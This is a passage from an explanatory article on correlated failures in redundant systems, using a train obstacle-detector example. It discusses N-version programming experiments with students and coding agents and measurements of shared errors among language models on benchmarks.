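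Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ<sub>A</sub> for one and θ<sub>B</sub> for the other. Both detectors miss obstacle *x* with probability θ<sub>A</sub>(*x*) × θ<sub>B</sub>(*x*), and averaging over all obstacles gives a joint miss rate of

*p*<sub>A</sub>*p*<sub>B</sub> + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>).

The covariance is positive if obstacles that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. If the two difficulty functions are identical, the covariance equals the variance described earlier. If the covariance is negative, the models fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

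Suppose A uses a camera and has trouble with snow at night, while B uses radar and has trouble with fallen branches. Each problem affects a different 1% of obstacles. For each detector, θ is 0.09 on the obstacles it finds hard and 0.0001 on the rest. Each detector still misses about 1 in 1,000 obstacles overall. Both miss the same obstacle about once in 5 million, which is about a fifth as often as if they failed independently.

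The advantage disappears quickly if the hard obstacles overlap:

| Share of A's hard obstacles that are also hard for B | Joint misses per million obstacles |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.2 |
| 1% | 1 |
| 10% | 8 |
| 50% | 41 |
| All | 81 |

The detectors do better than independence only if fewer than 1 in 100 of the obstacles that are hard for the camera detector are also hard for the radar detector. A branch on the line on a dark, foggy night might be enough to break that condition. Littlewood expected negatively correlated failures to be very rare in practice, but Bishop found some between individual faults in the reactor-protection programs. One program's fault always produced a wrong 1 and the other's always produced a wrong 0, so the two faults could never make both programs wrong at once.

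Using different methods helps even when the covariance is positive. If two A detectors would fail together as often as two B detectors, then one of each will on average do at least as well as either matched pair. Littlewood made the same comparison for hardware, using invented failure data for two types of component, and estimated that a matched pair would fail on 9.1% or 7.6% of demands, depending on the type, and a mixed pair on 6.6%. The mixed pair's failure rate is still more than twice the 2.9% that independence would have given.

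If B is the weaker detector, the operator has to weigh its extra misses against the smaller overlap in failures. The crude radar checker misses 1 obstacle in 100, but its misses are independent of the main model's, so both miss only 1 in 100,000. Two A detectors, with the difficulties in the earlier example, would both miss 8 in 100,000. A poor detector of a different kind can therefore be a better addition than a second good one, if the operator can tolerate its wrong stops.

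These comparisons are also between averages. If an operator has tested two particular A detectors and found that they never miss the same obstacles, it has good reason to prefer them to an untested mixture.

### Why pairwise figures are not enough for three models

The joint miss rate of two detectors measures how often they fail together, but with three detectors, the joint miss rates of the three possible pairs are not enough to determine how often all three fail together.

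Suppose three models are each wrong on 10% of cases, and each pair is wrong together on 2%. The correlation between any two models' errors is then 0.11. At least two quite different sets of models fit this description. Whenever two models are wrong, the third is also wrong in one set and right in the other.

| | Joint errors always involve all three | Joint errors never involve all three |
| --- | --- | --- |
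| No model wrong | 74% | 76% |
| Exactly one wrong | 24% | 18% |
| Exactly two wrong | 0% | 6% |
| All three wrong | 2% | 0% |
| Majority vote wrong | 2% | 6% |

The second set has an all-wrong rate of zero, so it is ideal for a train that brakes when any one detector sees an obstacle. With a majority vote, however, it fails three times as often as the first set. An operator who knew only the pairwise figures could not tell which set it had, and so could not choose the voting rule sensibly.

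Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more models, no formula based on pairwise correlations can recover the rate at which all of them are wrong together. In the paper's example, three models are each wrong half the time, and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, as if the models were independent. In one arrangement, either none or two of the models are wrong on each case, so the three are never all wrong together. In another, either one or three are wrong, and all three are wrong together on 25% of cases. If the models were independent, the rate would be 12.5%. Adding independent models extends the example to larger sets. Chen describes the mathematics as classical, and the new contribution is applying it to language models, for which pairwise error correlation is the usual measure.

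In the train example, the two models of joint failure described above give almost the same joint miss rate for any pair of detectors, but their rates for three detectors differ by a factor of 11. With a hard 1% of obstacles, the pair missed 81 in a million, and a beta factor of 8% gives almost exactly the same result. A third detector is then added, and any one of the three can stop the train. Under the beta-factor model, 8% of a detector's misses have causes that defeat every channel, so the joint miss rate stays at about 80 in a million. Under the Eckhardt–Lee model, all three detectors miss a hard obstacle with probability 0.09³, so the joint miss rate falls to about 7 in a million.

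How often all the models fail together depends partly on whether some inputs defeat every model. Chen considers a mixture in which all models fail together on a share π of cases and fail independently on the rest. As the number of models grows, the all-wrong rate falls towards π but no further. The single-factor Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model, predicts a rate that falls towards zero when fitted to the same pairwise correlation. It matches the mixture exactly for two models but increasingly underestimates the all-wrong rate for larger sets. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the 67 language models in Chen's study were all wrong about 2.5 times as often as the copula predicted.

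### Adding more models

A majority vote reduces errors only on inputs that most models get right. If an obstacle has a difficulty of 0.6, one detector has a 60% chance of missing it, a majority vote of three has a 65% chance, and a majority vote of a hundred will almost certainly miss it. As the number of voters grows, the system's miss rate approaches the share of obstacles with a difficulty above one half, plus half the share at exactly one half.

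Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of difficulty, the proportion of programs that fail on a given input, so they applied the formula to several hypothetical distributions. In one, no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail, and a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A five-program majority reduces the failure rate about a hundredfold, but if failures were independent, the reduction would be more than a hundred-thousandfold. Getting below 1 failure in a billion takes 17 programs, compared with five under independence. In another distribution, some inputs cause more than half of all programs to fail, and seven programs give the lowest failure rate. Beyond seven, adding programs increases failures on those inputs more than it reduces failures on the rest, although even a very large panel is still better than a single program. If no input causes more than half of all programs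 to fail, a majority vote is on average at least as good as one program.

If the one-out-of-two rule is extended to more detectors, the train stops when any of them reports an obstacle. The rate of missed obstacles then has a much lower limit, because adding detectors eventually leaves only the obstacles that the whole population would miss. But each extra detector adds its own wrong stops, and with ten detectors the train would brake wrongly on about 10 clear sections in 10,000.

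Chen gives an upper limit on the accuracy of any rule that picks one of the models' answers. Such rules include majority votes, routers that send each question to one chosen model, and cascades that start with a cheap model and pass difficult questions to a stronger one. The limit is 100% minus the all-wrong rate, because when every model is wrong there is no right answer to pick. The most a rule can gain over the best single model is therefore that model's error rate minus the all-wrong rate. In the three-model example, the first set has a limit of 98%, which the majority vote already reaches, so no other rule can do better. The second set has a limit of 100% and the vote achieves 94%, so a rule that better identifies which model is right could gain up to 6 percentage points.

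This ceiling doesn't apply to systems that construct a new answer. If one detector estimates an obstacle's distance as 780 metres and another as 820, both may be outside the tolerance while their average is correct. Averaging would not cancel errors in the same direction.

Chen also turns the ceiling into a test that needs only one set of graded questions. The number of questions that every model gets wrong gives a lower confidence limit on the all-wrong rate, and therefore an upper limit on what any selection rule could gain. This helps a buyer decide whether a router is worth its cost. A safety case needs an upper confidence limit on that rate, because the operator has to show that joint failures are rare enough, and seeing none in a small sample would not show that.

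Asking one model the same question several times has a similar limit. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) assume that each sample is wrong with probability ε and that the errors of any two samples have correlation ρ. The system's error rate then stays above ρε, however many samples it takes. If each sample is wrong on 10% of questions and the correlation is 0.5, the limit is 5%. This limit rests on an assumption about how samples share failures, not a measurement, and, like the beta factor, it treats the shared part as a fixed proportion.

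### A channel that may be perfect

All these calculations depend on how far the channels' failures overlap. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby described a case where an assessor doesn't need to know this. One channel can be as complex as a trained model, but the other must be simple enough that it may contain no faults.

Suppose a level crossing has a light beam across the track, and a few lines of software request braking whenever something blocks the beam as a train approaches. An assessor might check every possible state of this software and become 99% confident that it will not fail on any demand. The remaining 1% is the software's *probability of imperfection*.

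This is different from failing on 1 demand in 100. A channel with that failure rate certainly has weaknesses, and they may coincide with the detector's. A 1% probability of imperfection expresses doubt about the software as a whole, which either has a fault or does not, whichever obstacle comes next. The argument uses this difference:

1. The pair misses an obstacle only if the trained detector misses it and the simple channel also fails.
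2. The simple channel can fail only if it is imperfect. The joint miss rate therefore cannot exceed the probability that the detector misses the obstacle and the simple channel is imperfect.
3. Imperfection does not vary from one obstacle to the next. If the assessor knows that the detector misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, learning that the simple channel is imperfect would not change that figure.
4. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied, which gives at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000.

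The bound is conservative because it assumes an imperfect channel fails on every obstacle the detector misses. It requires no estimate of θ, β or any correlation.

But few channels qualify. The radar checker that misses 1 obstacle in 100 is known to be imperfect, and so is any trained detector with a measured miss rate above zero. The beam qualifies because its task is narrow, but it protects only the crossing. The claim of perfection also covers only the software, so the assessor has to account separately for a broken lamp or receiver.

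The third step assumes that the assessor knows the detector's miss rate. In practice, both the miss rate and the simple channel's probability of imperfection are uncertain, and the same doubt may affect both. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the specification leaves out something important about the crossing. If it does, the detector misses 1 obstacle in 20 and the simple channel is certainly imperfect. If it does not, the detector misses 1 in 2,000 and the simple channel is perfect. The average miss rate is still about 1 in 1,000 and the probability of imperfection is still 1%, so multiplying them again gives 1 in 100,000. But the bound should now be 1% × 1/20, or 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times higher. Ariane 5's specification had an omission of this kind, a missing trajectory, which would have cast doubt on a simple second channel written from the same document.

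## Experiments with separately written programs

The formulas for joint failure need a figure for the overlap between channels. Researchers have measured this overlap in conventional software by having many people write the same program separately, running all the versions on the same inputs and counting how often several failed at once. The best-known of these experiments dates from the 1980s. In 2026, researchers in Stockholm and Montreal repeated it with AI coding agents in place of the programmers.

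### Twenty-seven student programs

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs also fail independently, the assumption that made N-version programming attractive (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18, all from one specification. The program, part of a hypothetical anti-missile system, takes the x-y coordinates of up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions (for instance, whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 yes-or-no results. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any result differed from that of a heavily tested reference program.

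The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and they e-mailed their questions to the experimenters. Each student received 15 worked examples and a function for comparing numbers to a limited precision. A finished program then had to pass 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson drew a different 200 for each program, because testing them all on the same cases might have removed the same faults from every version. The programs that passed were then run on a million more random cases, equivalent to about twenty years of service if the radar detects something unusual every ten minutes.

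Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. The worst failed 9,656 times.

The test for independence starts from these individual failure rates, *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>27</sub>:

1. If failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on a given case is *P*<sub>0</sub> = (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *p*<sub>27</sub>).
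2. The probability *P*<sub>1</sub> that exactly one fails follows in the same way, by adding up the 27 possibilities.
3. Two or more fail with probability *P*<sub>more</sub> = 1 − *P*<sub>0</sub> − *P*<sub>1</sub>. Over *n* cases, this should happen about *nP*<sub>more</sub> times, with a standard deviation of √(*nP*<sub>more</sub>(1 − *P*<sub>more</sub>)).

*Reliability via N-version programming?*, a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, gives 127 as the expected number of inputs on which at least two of the 27 versions would fail if they failed independently. The observed number was 1,255, which is about 100 standard deviations higher; 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Exactly two versions failed on 551 of those inputs, three failed on 343, and eight failed on two.

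All the common faults that Knight and Leveson examined involved versions from both universities, so a shared teacher or computer room doesn't explain the overlap. Version 20, from California, failed on all 323 inputs on which version 8, from Virginia, failed.

The programs contained 45 faults, and about half of these involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but other students checked for only one of these. One program with this fault failed 231 times, and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed.

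Knight and Leveson offered two main explanations for so many shared faults. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, as in the Eckhardt–Lee model, and the students largely agreed on which parts were hardest. Or testing may catch mistakes unique to one program more easily, so the faults that remain are disproportionately shared. If the second explanation is right, improving each channel by ordinary testing will make the remaining failures more correlated.

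They concluded only that independence did not hold for this one problem, so a reliability estimate that assumes independence may be too high. They explicitly declined to conclude that N-version programming does not work.

### The argument over method

Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), since 1975, thought the experiment had tested something other than N-version programming. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a process in which teams work under strict isolation rules. The rules are meant to block "fault leaks" through, for example, a casual conversation, a shared manual or the same faulty compiler. A coordinating team answers all questions in writing and keeps the records. The specification can require the teams to use different algorithms, languages and tools. Avizienis called it a conjecture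 that independent effort would make identical faults much rarer.

Avizienis and three of his former students criticised the 1986 work in several papers and a thesis, which Knight and Leveson quote at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics objected that the student programmers had followed a "casual programming process", that 200 acceptance cases were far too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. He and Michael Lyu pointed to their own flight-control experiment, in which six teams worked in six programming languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Later testing found five more faults, including one identical pair, and code inspection found another six, all different.

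In their reply, Knight and Leveson argued that counts of identical faults cannot settle the matter, because a voter compares outputs, and different mistakes in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. They had found many such cases in their own versions. The UCLA team had published no failure rates for the six programs and no test of independence. Knight and Leveson also noted that identical faults made up a much larger share of faults after acceptance (2 of 11) than before it (2 of 82). The first share rests on very few faults, but the difference is in the direction that their second explanation predicts.

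They added that the 200 cases were an entry check for the experiment, in addition to the students' own testing. The average version failed on 7 cases in 10,000, a lower rate than any the UCLA group had published. As for isolation, some of their programmers were 3,000 miles apart and had never met.

The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages because it prescribed algorithms and a series of intermediate results for the versions to compare. Prescribing these makes voting easier, but Knight and Leveson thought it left the designs identical "for all practical purposes". An organisation that wants its channels to be easy to compare may therefore have to accept less diversity between them.

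Knight and Leveson had the stronger case on independence. A later experiment led by NASA also rejected it. That experiment collected 20 versions from four universities using a method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. But the critics fairly complained that nobody had run the same problem under both a casual process and a rigorous one to see whether the overlap shrank, and that all these experiments used students.

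### Three ordinary versions or one good one

Versions that fail together more often than chance can still be worth having. In *N-version Design vs. One Good Version* (1997), Les Hatton concluded that diverse channels in parallel are significantly better than even the best single programs, especially where failure is expensive. He compared writing three programs of ordinary quality and taking a majority vote with putting the same total effort into one excellent program. The three programs are the better choice if voting reduces failures by a larger factor than the extra effort on a single program would, whether or not they fail independently.

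The conclusion then depends on the size of that factor. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated it from the 1986 data. A single program failed on about 698 inputs in a million, and a majority of three, averaged over all possible triples, failed on about 37, so voting reduced failures by a factor of 19. To imitate a better development process, they removed the worst programs one at a time. The factor fell to 11 after the first removal and to 7 after the fourth, but then mostly rose, reaching 92 after 15. They read this as support for Hatton's further claim that diversity helps more as the programs get better.

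The NASA data showed the opposite trend. The experimenters ran the 20 versions under six conditions, some with simulated sensor failures. Voting reduced failures by a factor of only 2.1 in the condition where single versions were most reliable, but by a factor of 64 in one where they failed far more often. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that a developer can hardly tell in advance which trend will apply, and so cannot assume that buying three versions is always the better choice. They acknowledged that neither experiment was designed to answer this question.

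### Forty-eight programs from coding agents

Hatton's comparison looks different when a version costs almost nothing to write. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to five coding-agent systems, which let a language model write, run and correct code: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. The researchers combined 23 underlying models with three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust) and ran each of the 69 configurations once. The agents received the original document, the 15 examples and the comparison function, but no hints about algorithms.

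Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the screen of 200 test cases. Twelve of the other 21 never delivered the required program, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong answer. Shape of Code points out that the agents had no chance to repair a rejected program.

All 48 programs then ran on the same million inputs. This time 27 never failed, two failed between 10 and 99 times, 18 failed between 100 and 1,000 times, and one failed 10,469 times. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on about 115 of the inputs. Ron and colleagues counted 429 such inputs, an excess of 29 standard deviations.

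Using different agent systems or programming languages did little to stop programs from failing on the same inputs. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 87 of 158 pairs from different systems (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same system (65%). Of the pairs written in different languages, 81 of 146 (55%) did so.

Most of this comes from a single group of programs. The published totals fit a group of 18 that all fail on the same 419 inputs, made up of the worst program and 17 of the 18 programs in the 100–1,000 range. Sixteen of the group fail on no other inputs. The pair counts suggest that eight of these sixteen are in Rust, four in Pascal and four in Python. Two further programs both fail on 10 other inputs, which brings the total to 429.

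### The wrong circle

The recurring mistake is in two of the 15 conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method finds the minimum enclosing circle, the smallest circle that covers all three points. Many of the programs instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three.

The two circles are the same for a triangle with three acute angles, but very different for one that is nearly flat. Take the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1). A circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) covers all of them, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 13. If the specification requires a check of whether the points fit in a circle of radius 6, the correct output is yes, but a program with the mistake outputs no.

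Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems too generous here, because the question of whether three points fit inside a circle is clear enough, and the agents used the wrong geometry to answer it. Their explanation fits a disagreement over angles better. Some programs written by a Gemini model measured an angle from the other side and adjusted the threshold to match, which sometimes gives a different answer from the reference program when the angle is close to the threshold. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson described this comparison problem in 1989, and it is debatable whether either program is wrong.

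The screen was also unlikely to catch the circle mistake. A fault that appears on 419 inputs in a million has about an 8% chance of showing up in 200 random cases. In 10,000 cases the chance would have been about 98%, so a longer test of each program against a trusted reference would have rejected nearly all the affected programs. Most real projects have no trusted reference, but they can compare the versions with each other. On the 419 inputs, 30 of the 48 programs were right, so comparing all 48 on any one of those inputs would have exposed the disagreement. Developers can therefore benefit from extra versions during testing even if they never put a voter into service.

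### What the vote removed

Ron and colleagues found that majority voting reduced the mean number of failures. Across all 17,296 possible sets of three from the 48 programs, the mean was 131, compared with 387 for a single program. 68% of the sets never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

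The averages combine two very different effects. Of the 387 failures, about 230 are on inputs that only one program gets wrong, and a majority vote removes all of them. The other 157 are on the 419 shared inputs. A vote fails on these if at least two of its three programs belong to the group of 18, which is true of 5,406 sets, or 31%. Voting therefore reduced the shared failures only from 157 to 131. The only other sets that failed were the 46 that contain both of the programs that share the 10 other inputs.

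Most of the failures that voting removed came from one bad program. That program's 10,469 failures account for 56% of the single-program total, and without it the mean is 173. Sets of three drawn from the remaining 47 programs have a mean of 123, an improvement of 29%, compared with 66% for all 48. The 1986 data show a milder form of the same effect, with the gain from voting dropping from 19 to 11 when the worst program is left out. Voting protects well against an occasional very bad program, and an operator who cannot tell which program is bad may value that. Better screening would also have found the program with 10,469 failures, since it failed on about 1 case in 100.

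A comparison of the two experiments is less flattering to the agents than their individual failure rates suggest.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Mean failures of one program, per million inputs | about 700 | 387 |
| Mean failures of a majority of three | 37 | 131 |
| Most programs failing on one input | 8 | 18 |
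| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |

The average agent program failed about half as often as the average student program, yet three agent programs failed together more than three times as often as three student programs. The exact ratio means little because the two campaigns drew their inputs differently. The agent programs failed together more often because their mistakes were concentrated on one piece of geometry, while the students' mistakes were more numerous but more scattered.

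The usual statistic doesn't show this. According to the last two rows, coincident failures were 10 times as frequent as expected in 1986 and only 3.7 times in 2026. But that statistic counts an input once, whether it makes two programs fail or 18. Counting each pair of programs that fails together on an input gives about 4,550 joint failures for the students' programs, 36 times the 128 expected under independence, and about 64,000 for the agents' programs, about 550 times the expected 116. The pair count is more relevant to someone about to install two or three of these programs.

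Adding voters would reduce failures only slowly. The 419 inputs have an Eckhardt–Lee difficulty of 18/48, or 0.375. Because this is below one half, larger panels eventually get them right, but 27% of five-program panels would still fail. A system with a safe state can do better by running a pair of programs and stopping whenever they disagree, since both programs in a random pair are wrong on only about 57 inputs in a million.

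### One problem and one run

All of these figures come from one specification for a program of a few hundred lines. Another problem might have no trap like the circle, or several. The specification has also been public since the 1980s, so the models may have been trained on it and on programs written from it. Ron and colleagues list shared training data among the reasons the agents may not have been independent, but their experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the difficult geometry.

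The ranking of the agents is also uncertain, because each configuration was run only once. None of the 11 admitted Codex programs failed on any input, but Shape of Code's *A model of fault experiences for a single functionality program* (2026) analyses a somewhat different set of programs from the same project, in which one Codex program failed 421 times and another about 10,000 times. The absence of failures among the 11 programs is therefore weak grounds for dropping diversity and buying only from that supplier.

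The same post gives some idea of how much chance in the inputs affects the results. Fourteen programs in its set had exactly 421 failures, and the blogger ran two of them, from different vendors and in different languages, on five fresh sets of a million inputs. Their failure counts ranged from 372 to 452, but the two never differed by more than 2 on the same set. New inputs therefore barely change the result, although rerunning the agents apparently can change it.

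The train's detectors are also harder to correct than these programs. An engineer who reads the code can find the circle mistake and correct it in every version, which eliminates the 419 shared failures. A trained detector that misses grey boulders in fog has no faulty line to correct, and retraining it may replace those errors with others. However, trained models usually make errors far more often than 419 times in a million, which makes it easier to count how many they share.

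## Measuring shared errors in trained models

A few thousand test cases may be enough to show that trained models fail together, whereas Ron and colleagues ran their programs on a million inputs. The count of shared failures is only as accurate as the answers recorded as correct, and for language models those answers have been a bigger problem than expected.

### Who is wrong where

Every model has to answer the same cases under the same conditions, and each case needs a known right answer. The tester records the errors in a table with one row per case and one column per model. Published accuracy scores give only the column totals, which are not enough to work out how often two models failed on the same case. A buyer therefore has to ask suppliers for case-by-case results or run the models itself.

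An early count of this kind dates from 2019. Machida, in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, trained three models on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and tested them on 10,000 others. One was a neural network, one a random forest (many decision trees that vote) and one a support vector machine (an older method that draws boundaries between classes). His published figures give these overlaps:

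| Models that were wrong | Images out of 10,000 | Expected if failures were independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network | 109 | |
| Random forest | 293 | |
| Support vector machine | 296 | |
| Network and forest | 82 | 3 |
| Network and vector machine | 73 | 3 |
| Forest and vector machine | 170 | 9 |
| All three | 66 | 0.1 |

All three models were simultaneously wrong on 0.66% of cases, hundreds of times the rate expected if their errors were independent. The network was the most accurate of the three, but both other models were also wrong on 66 of the 109 cases it got wrong.

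From the same counts, at least two models are wrong on 82 + 73 + 170 − 2 × 66 = 193 images, so a majority vote of the three would be right 98.07% of the time, compared with 98.91% for the network alone. The figure for the vote is slightly pessimistic, because two wrong models may name different digits, and the system could then detect that it has no majority. Machida also tried three neural networks of different designs. All three were wrong on only 29 images, but by the same arithmetic a vote would have failed on 90, compared with 89 for the best network.

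### Agreement by chance

Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared error, because accurate models agree whenever they are both right. If two models are each right on 90% of cases and fail independently, they are both right or both wrong on 82%. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, takes the agreement above this expected level and divides it by the most that was possible:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

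If the two models fail together on 5% of cases, the observed agreement is 90% and κ is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. κ is 0 if their failures are independent and 1 if they fail on exactly the same cases.

Kappa can mislead when failures are rare. In the earlier example with a hard 1% of obstacles, two train detectors each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000, and both miss 81 of the same million obstacles. Their kappa is only 0.08, close to the 0 expected under independence, yet they fail together 81 times as often as independent detectors would. For a safety function, the number of joint failures and its ratio to the number expected under independence are more useful than a correlation.

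Multiple-choice questions add a second kind of chance agreement. If two models both get a four-option question wrong and pick at random among the three wrong options, they will choose the same one a third of the time. Whether two errors can differ depends on the system. A detector that misses an obstacle can only report clear track, so two misses are always the same error. Two systems that estimate the position of a lane can be wrong in different ways, and their disagreement at least gives a warning.

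*Mitigating potential deviations*, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, distinguishes between whether channels fail together and whether they fail identically. It cites work on character recognition from the late 1990s in which the benefit of diversity depended on both. The paper is part of the University of York's published guidance for automated vehicles and came out of TIGARS, a project on the assurance of autonomous road vehicles. It advises developers not to assume that failures are independent and to base their estimates of correlation on experimental data where they can.

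### How many cases are enough

Suppose the operator has recordings of 10,000 obstacles. Each detector misses 10 of them, and both miss the same 3. If the detectors failed independently, they would both miss only 0.01 obstacles on average, so they almost certainly share a weakness. The size of that weakness is much less certain, because the exact 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 in 10,000.

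A test with no joint misses also gives an upper limit on the joint miss rate. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no joint miss in *n* obstacles is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives an *r* of about 3/*n*, so ten thousand obstacles without a joint miss show only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. Measuring the rate takes more data than bounding it. To estimate it to within about 20% either way, the operator needs roughly 100 joint misses, or 1.2 million obstacles if both detectors miss the same 81 in a million.

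An operator with detector A already in service can test detector B on the obstacles A is known to have missed. The joint miss rate equals A's miss rate multiplied by the share of A's misses that B also misses. If A missed 200 of about 200,000 obstacles and B misses 16 of those 200, the share is 8% and the joint miss rate is about 8 in 100,000. This method doesn't reduce the number of obstacles needed, but it lets the operator assess B before fitting it to a train. The record of A's misses must not depend on B. If staff learn of A's misses only because B braked, the record omits the obstacles that both detectors missed.

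### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models, mostly using two public leaderboards that record each model's answers to thousands of exam questions. The data from Helm, run by Stanford, covered 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. The data from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The rate of shared wrong answers there was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

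When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often in their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. On Helm, their regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both get wrong. This rises to 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate, whereas a shared company adds only 2 points. On the Hugging Face data, the same gain in accuracy adds about 5 points, a shared company 7 and a shared architecture 8. Models bought from two leading developers may therefore still make the same errors.

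Models from different companies can also make nearly identical errors. A Google model and one from Writer, another developer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

These percentages measure how often two models agree on the questions both got wrong, not the joint failure rate, which is the share of all questions that both got wrong. Two models that each fail on 20% of questions might both fail on 4% of questions or on 15%, and either figure is compatible with 60% agreement.

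Faulty answer keys may also explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. If the recorded answer is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer are marked as making the same error. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, the collection behind both leaderboards, contain errors. Questions with wrong answer keys make up a larger share of a good model's apparent errors than of a poor model's, so they would make good models look more alike.

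### Seventeen problems that no model could solve

Chen's test of 67 language models from 21 providers shows how much bad answer keys can distort measurements of shared errors. In the results first published in June 2026, every model was marked wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). These problems produced the 2.5-fold excess over the copula mentioned earlier and seemed to be direct evidence of an industry-wide blind spot.

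Chen has since corrected this result in the September update to *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), which reports that an audit traced all 17 problems to errors in the evaluation. Sixteen were grading defects, such as a reference answer of "864 inches²" that no response could match, and the last involved a truncated answer. The count is now 0 of 330, so the 2.5-fold excess over the copula no longer exists. The correction does not affect the proof that pairwise figures cannot determine the all-wrong rate.

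The mistake was hard to spot because a defective reference answer causes every model to be marked wrong on the same question, as a real shared blind spot would. Adding models makes it less likely that all of them fail a question by coincidence, but it doesn't remove the defective questions, so the apparent excess of shared errors grew with the number of models. No further statistical test on the same marks could have distinguished the two explanations, so somebody had to read the 17 problems.

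Chen also withdrew a second result. The first release reported that all the models failed on 10 of 79 difficult science questions when they answered without seeing the options, but most of those 10 made no sense without their options. Of the 54 questions left after screening out such questions, none was missed by every model under the main grading rule, though 4 were under the strictest one.

The corrected zero is weak support for a safety claim. With 330 problems, the 95% upper limit on the all-wrong rate is 0.9%, nine times the miss rate of one detector on the example train. The zero also counts only problems that all 67 models got wrong. Adding a model to a set cannot raise the all-wrong rate, so a pair chosen from the 67 could easily have a much higher rate.

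Evaluators should check apparent failures before measuring shared errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit that sorts these failures into model errors, grader errors (a right answer marked wrong) and benchmark errors (a defective question or reference answer). Only model errors belong in a count of shared failures. Grader and benchmark errors can also distort comparisons between models. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place on a set of school mathematics problems after researchers revised the flawed questions.

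### Medicine and Colombian law

Two other tests from 2026 include both a count of the questions that every model got wrong and a majority vote among the models. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave medical examination questions to a main group of 12 models from six providers. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, wrote new questions with students and legal experts and gave them to 15 models.

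| | Medical examinations | Colombian law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice questions | 3,076 | 305 |
| Best single model | 88.3% | 90.5% |
| Majority vote of all models | 88.0% | 84.3% |
| At least one model right | 96.5% | 98.4% |
| Questions every model got wrong | 107 | 5 |
| Of these, doubtful questions | 65 | 3 |

All 12 medical models were wrong on 3.5% of the questions (confidence interval 2.9% to 4.2%). If they had failed independently, that would have happened on roughly one question in a billion. Doubtful answer keys affect the 3.5% figure more than sampling error does. A newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5, flagged the key as wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions that all 12 models got wrong, and excluding those lowers the rate to 1.4%. It flagged only 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. Claude Opus 5.5 may share the mistakes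 it was meant to find, and no clinician settled the disputed answers, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 1.4%.

Of the five law questions that every model got wrong, one asks about a document the models did not receive, one is ambiguous, and one depends on a contested doctrine. The correct option for the other two was "both" or "none", and models tend to choose a concrete answer instead.

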